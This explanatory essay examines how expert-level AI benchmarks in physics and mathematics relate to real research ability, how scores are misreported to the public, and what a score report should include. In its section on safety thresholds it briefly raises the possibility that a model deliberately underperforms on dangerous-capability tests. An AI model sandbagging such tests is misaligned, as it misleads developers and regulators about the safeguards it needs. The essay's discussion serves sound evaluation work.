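The contrast between the fields is probably due largely to the parts of research that an exam leaves out. A mathematical conjecture is already precisely stated, and a proof or counterexample can be checked without an experiment, so an agent can try thousands of ideas and discard those that fail. Ansari and colleagues point out that a physics researcher also has to build a model of the situation and decide which assumptions are appropriate. The writer of an exam question has already done that work, so a physics exam resembles physics research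 less than a mathematics exam resembles the search for a proof.

This explanation would be easy to test within physics. Experts could write two versions of each research problem, one with the assumptions spelled out and one without. If agents did much better when the assumptions were spelled out, choosing the assumptions would be the obstacle.

Even in mathematics, AI's well-known successes don't show that exams rank models correctly. In Epoch AI's trial on Erdős problems, four of the five models scored zero, so the results can't be used to check how exams rank those four.

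### Do exams overstate or understate ability?

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They think exam scores overstate how useful a model will be, because much real work is hard to check. They also expect that how fast AI has effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability.

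The way companies train models is a good reason to expect a gap between test scores and performance in real work. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Exam writers favor the same kind of task because it is easy to grade. Test scores may therefore rise fastest in the areas where training is easiest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

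OpenAI's 46%, the rejected research papers and METR's results on designing evaluations are all evidence of a gap. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Opus 5.5's progress on designing evaluations shows that models are improving at open-ended work too, and we have no common scale for comparing that progress with the growth of time horizons. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The results in mathematics also limit the argument, because a problem can take great originality to solve and still have a solution that is easy to check.

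Others argue that exams understate what models can do, because wrong answer keys and poor graders lower scores and no score can exceed 100%. The physics audit strongly supports the point about errors, and the mathematics results support the point about the 100% limit. Correcting an exam still doesn't make it more like real work. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 90% on most of the physics tests, but agents built on GPT models didn't solve the open problems.

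Both arguments can therefore be right about the same exam. Its faults can make a model look worse than it is at well-posed questions, while its narrow range of tasks overstates the model's usefulness. A buyer can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

Epoch AI makes a more modest case for reasoning benchmarks, arguing that they can help show whether a model failed at a long practical task because it had trouble reasoning through the problems along the way. The failure alone doesn't show the cause.

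The physics audit gives this idea some support. It covered 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong on at least three of four attempts, and found recurring faults. Sometimes the model answered a slightly different question. In one problem about light passing through two slits, it used the wavelength that the question excluded. It also overlooked special cases. For example, it accepted that a material is superconducting when the question allowed for electrons that can't move between sites.

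In other answers, the model applied a correct result where it didn't hold. In a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model treated the fragments' landing points as their positions at a single moment, although the fragments can land at different times.

Similar faults have appeared in longer work by other models. METR saw Mythos 5 misread nuanced instructions on difficult software tasks, and Schwartz found that Claude had based a whole paper on a formula carried over from a different physical system. These few cases suggest that a wrong answer on an exam can reveal a weakness that matters in real work, even when the total score predicts little.

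An exam can reveal such a weakness only if its questions allow it to appear. The physics questions all specified what to calculate, so they could not have revealed the fault that METR observed in Mythos 5's open-ended research, where the model had to decide what was worth measuring.

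## Reporting results to the public and to governments

Most people know an expert test only from a score in a headline, without seeing the questions. They weigh that score against their own experience with AI, which may contradict it.

### Why progress can be hard to see

TIME published *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many mainstream news sites hadn't mentioned o3, and several had run headlines about a slowdown in AI progress. Lovely argued that progress had continued where most people don't look. In June 2023, the best model barely beat random guessing on GPQA's hardest questions, but by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had outscored the human experts. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the best score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. OpenAI later found faulty tasks and leaked answers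 in that test, which may explain some of the rise but probably not most of it.

Lovely worried mainly about policymakers. If they keep seeing chatbots make basic mistakes, they may dismiss advances in specialized fields and be unprepared for what the models can do.

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy described two groups of people who were talking past each other. One group had tried a free version of ChatGPT at some point and still laughed at its mistakes. The other paid for the newest agents, used them for programming, mathematics or research, and was often astonished. Karpathy had seen viral videos of ChatGPT's voice mode getting the car-wash question wrong. Willison (2026), who quotes him, adds that the voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which suggests a model from the time of GPT-4o, though people might expect the AI they can talk with to be the smartest one. The videos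 were therefore poor evidence about the best models of the day.

These accounts combine three explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some people judge AI by an outdated model. Willison's example shows that even someone with the latest app can do this, but neither Lovely nor Karpathy estimates how many people do. Anyone can remedy this by trying a current model.

Other people have a current model but give it easy requests, and the evidence for this is better. The leading models already get nearly all elementary prompts right, so these users are unlikely to notice an improvement. They do notice failures. Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts partly for "shock value", meaning that a failure would surprise people. Across the 18 models they tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A model that miscounts coffee mugs in a photograph may still reason well about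 a contract. People in this group would need to see the model do harder work.

A harder question doesn't help people who can't check the answer, and neither does a newer model. They need a specialist to tell them whether the answer is right. Arena found that votes only weakly track factual accuracy, which supports the explanation that users can't check the answers.

A survey experiment could estimate how much each explanation matters. Researchers would ask people which model they last used and for what. They would then show one group a current model's answers to their own requests, a second group the model's answers to a specialist's questions, and a third group those same answers with the specialist's marks. If only the third group changed its opinion of AI, people's inability to check answers would be the main obstacle.

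### What "PhD-level" leaves out

Companies have a reason to exaggerate progress, because high scores on expert tests help sell models. When OpenAI launched FrontierScience, it said that the research part measures "real-world scientific research abilities" and that its own GPT-5.2 had scored highest. But the models worked on problems that someone else had already defined, and without human scores for comparison, readers couldn't tell whether GPT-5.2's 25% was good.

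"PhD-level" is a vaguer claim. It can mean that people with doctorates wrote the questions, that answering them takes doctoral training, or that a model can do the job of someone with a doctorate. GPQA supports only the first two. Lovely switches meanings, from "PhD-level science questions" to systems that "can match PhD-level expertise".

Riemer and Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney, in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, use the bar exam to explain why it is a mistake to assume that a model that passes a professional exam can do the job. A student who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, but a model that passes may be unable to counsel a nervous client or use judgment in an ambiguous case. The exam doesn't test those skills in people either, but it predicts them because people who have learned the law have usually picked up those skills along the way, and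 nobody can assume the same of a model.

AI models have gained real ability, and Riemer and Peter go too far when they argue that rising scores only mean that models have become better at the kinds of questions in the exam. If developers were only training models to do well on Humanity's Last Exam, the models shouldn't have improved much on new problems. But GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on unpublished research-level physics problems, and AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Even so, an exam score doesn't show how much of a scientist's or lawyer's job a model can do.

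Headlines can also contradict the people who made the test. The full headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* suggests that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam "might point to the first signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but the article reports that the exam's authors categorically reject that idea.

### The 90% score for humans

People often compare AI scores on Humanity's Last Exam with a human score of about 90%. Bronsdon (2025), in *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*, a blog post for the AI company Galileo, says "human grad students" scored nearly 90% when the best models barely scored 30%. Other versions attribute the 90% to human experts.

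No measurement appears to support either version. The exam's organizers didn't publish a score for human test-takers. The consulting company IntuitionLabs notes that the organizers' study didn't directly measure an overall human score, and the company Steel's benchmark registry lists the human score as "N/A". According to Scale AI, the experts who took part reviewed the questions but didn't sit the exam.

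The number is also implausible. The questions include translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, counting a hummingbird's tendons and identifying closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew. A graduate student in any one of these fields would have to guess at the others. A panel with the right specialist for every question would do much better, but it would probably still score only around 85%, because the organizers estimated that experts would dispute about 15% of the answers.

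The choice of human score can change how a model appears to compare with experts. Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% on the questions without images, which looks far below a human expert score of 90%. If specialists scored 65% in their own fields, as they did on GPQA, the model would look fairly close. Reporters who can't find out which people took the test should leave the comparison out.

### Who misjudged progress

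Forecasts provide a check on whether people expected too much or too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
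| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

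Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own, so the comparison doesn't use a neutral sample. Epoch AI also corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026. If the 94% result comes from the corrected version, the corrections may explain some of the rise since 2025. But models had already passed Todd's forecast by the end of 2025, a year early and before the corrections.

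The forecasts about the economy were much more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. People who expected AI to change little in daily life have been right so far, though many of them misjudged what the models would be able to do.

This partly supports Lovely. But the forecasters on Todd's panel were asked about specific benchmarks, and most of them still guessed too low, so progress can be hard to judge even for people who are focusing on the scores.

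Todd says one of his mistakes was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. This is consistent with the logistic curve from earlier. With a discrimination of 1, going from 2% to 4% takes a gain in ability of 0.71 units, and going from 10% to 20% takes 0.81. Going from 10% to 12%, also a two-point rise, takes only 0.20. A reporter who dismisses a rise from 2% to 4% as "just two points" may miss the start of a rapid climb.

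### How people misread METR's graph

METR's graph of time horizons is one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a list of common misreadings of the graph, written by one of the original paper's main authors. The newest model on the graph was then Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

METR's time horizon of almost five hours for Opus 4.5 means that the model would fail about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Many readers mistakenly thought the model could work alone for almost five hours. Nor could a company hand it every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, as METR's author notes. In METR's formula, with a slope of 1, the chance of success reaches 98% when a task is 1/49 as long as the horizon, which is about six minutes for Opus 4.5.

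Even the six-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR's data can't support claims about such high reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

The graph is based mostly on software and research tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, which would reduce five hours to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. None of the tasks required working with other people, although most human projects that last months do. A headline about AI doing "a month of human work" would suggest an ability that METR hadn't tested.

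Comparing the lengths of tasks can also mislead. Lee calculates that GPT-5's three-hour tasks are 5,400 times "harder" than the two-second tasks GPT-2 could do. The tasks are 5,400 times longer, but Fithian's analysis showed that this ratio doesn't measure how much harder they are.

METR's author still stands by the main result, the long-run trend. The error bars for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20, and the author did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. That uncertainty matters little on a graph that runs from seconds to hours, but it matters a lot in a story about which company's model is 10% ahead.

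### Safety thresholds and advice to governments

Expert tests also help developers decide which safeguards a model needs. A developer specifies a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone who has basic training make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model clearly lacks the ability, ordinary safeguards are enough.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it hadn't established that the model had done so. This is a sensible way to treat a test that a model has nearly mastered. Such a test can no longer show that the model is safe, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because answering questions about a weapon is much easier than building one. The developer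 needs harder tests, or trials of how much the model helps people with practical work, and should keep the stronger safeguards until it has the results.

A test that understates a model's ability is more dangerous than one that overstates it, because its low scores are falsely reassuring. Suppose a developer tightens its safeguards once a model can answer 60% of a set of hazardous questions, but a quarter of the answer keys are wrong. A model that can answer 70% of the questions would score 70% × 0.75 = 52.5%, and the developer would wrongly keep the weaker safeguards. To account for the wrong keys, the cutoff should be 60% × 0.75 = 45%.

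An understated score may lead a buyer to miss a bargain, but it may lead a regulator to allow the release of a dangerous model. Regulators should therefore ask who checked the answer keys, whether the model had suitable tools and whether it might have deliberately underperformed. Ansari and colleagues also warn that developers who train models to score well on a faulty test may be rewarding wrong answers and penalizing correct reasoning.

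Governments often receive the results of expert-level tests in summary form. The first International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 after the report was written, so Bengio added a note. He wrote that o3 did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and that it beat many human experts on some of them. He also wrote that there was no public information yet about how it handled open-ended real-world tasks.

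### What a report of a score should include

A news story or government briefing should give six pieces of information with a score:

1. The model, the date and the settings, including the version of the test. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, describes how the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro entered Artificial Analysis' index in fourth place and lost that place a week later. The index had changed to a new version, and the model was the same.
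2. The gap between the models, with its margin of error. If luck could explain the gap, the story shouldn't name a winner.
3. The highest score that the test allows. Lee reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%. A score of 90% on it is nearly perfect.
4. Who the humans were, if the story compares AI with people. Readers need to know how many took the test, whether they answered questions in their own field and what tools they had.
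5. One sample question. Tabarrok reproduces one from TheoPhysEval, the set of unpublished physics problems. Few readers could answer it, but they can see that it specifies the type of system, restricts the problem to one phase and names the construction to use. The model only has to carry out the work.
6. What the test left out. In physics, that includes choosing which simplified version of a problem to solve. Sous gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who won a Nobel Prize after guessing the form of a wavefunction for a huge number of interacting electrons. A direct calculation would have been beyond any computer.

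#### Rewriting a headline

The headline "AI scores 32% on research physics" would be an accurate but misleading description of GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on CritPt. A reporter could write almost the same headline today, since Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the original version with 35.7%.

Earlier coverage of CritPt drew broad conclusions from low scores. When Gemini 3 Pro led with 9.1%, The Decoder reported that top systems "still fall far short of acting as autonomous scientists". That was probably true, but the score couldn't establish it, because the test doesn't require models to act as scientists. Epoch AI describes the problems as "open-ended" and modeled on entry-level research projects, but each has a definite final answer.

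In its coverage of the corrected scores, The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that scores had been "as low as 30%" and climbed "as high as 94%", which sounds like one test before and after correction. The lowest original average was 7.5%, for Fable 5 on PRISM-Physics. Readers can't tell whether the 94% is GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected average on that same test or the share of CritPt problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

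For the 32% headline, the six pieces of information are these:

| Information | CritPt |
|---|---|
| Model, date and settings | GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, in figures published in September 2026. The official run had no agent harness, and the corrected run had tools. |
| Gap and margin | The official score is 3.7 points above Fable 5's, or fewer than three of the 70 problems. The margin on the 32.3% alone is up to 11 points either way. |
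| Highest possible score | Unknown for the official version. On the corrected version, the model solved 51 of 54 problems at least once, so at most three can be impossible. |
| Human baseline | None on the corrected problems |
| Sample question | Find the lowest energy of a small grid of interacting quantum magnets, to three decimal places. |
| Not tested | Choosing a problem, deciding what to assume and running experiments |

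A headline has room for very little of this, so most of it belongs in the opening paragraph. The corrected average of 87.5% is exactly seven-eighths, which makes a better headline possible:

> **AI answers seven in eight hard physics questions after experts correct the test**
>
> OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.5% on 54 research-level physics problems, according to a study published in September 2026. Its official score on the full set of 70 was 32%. For the new test, physicists clarified ambiguous problems and wrote their own answer key, and the model could use tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 78% and may be just as good, because the margin of error is up to nine points. One problem was to find the lowest energy of a small grid of quantum magnets. No physicists took the test for comparison, and the test didn't require the AI to come up with its own research questions. The researchers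 also tried similar AI systems on several unsolved physics problems, and the systems didn't fully solve any.
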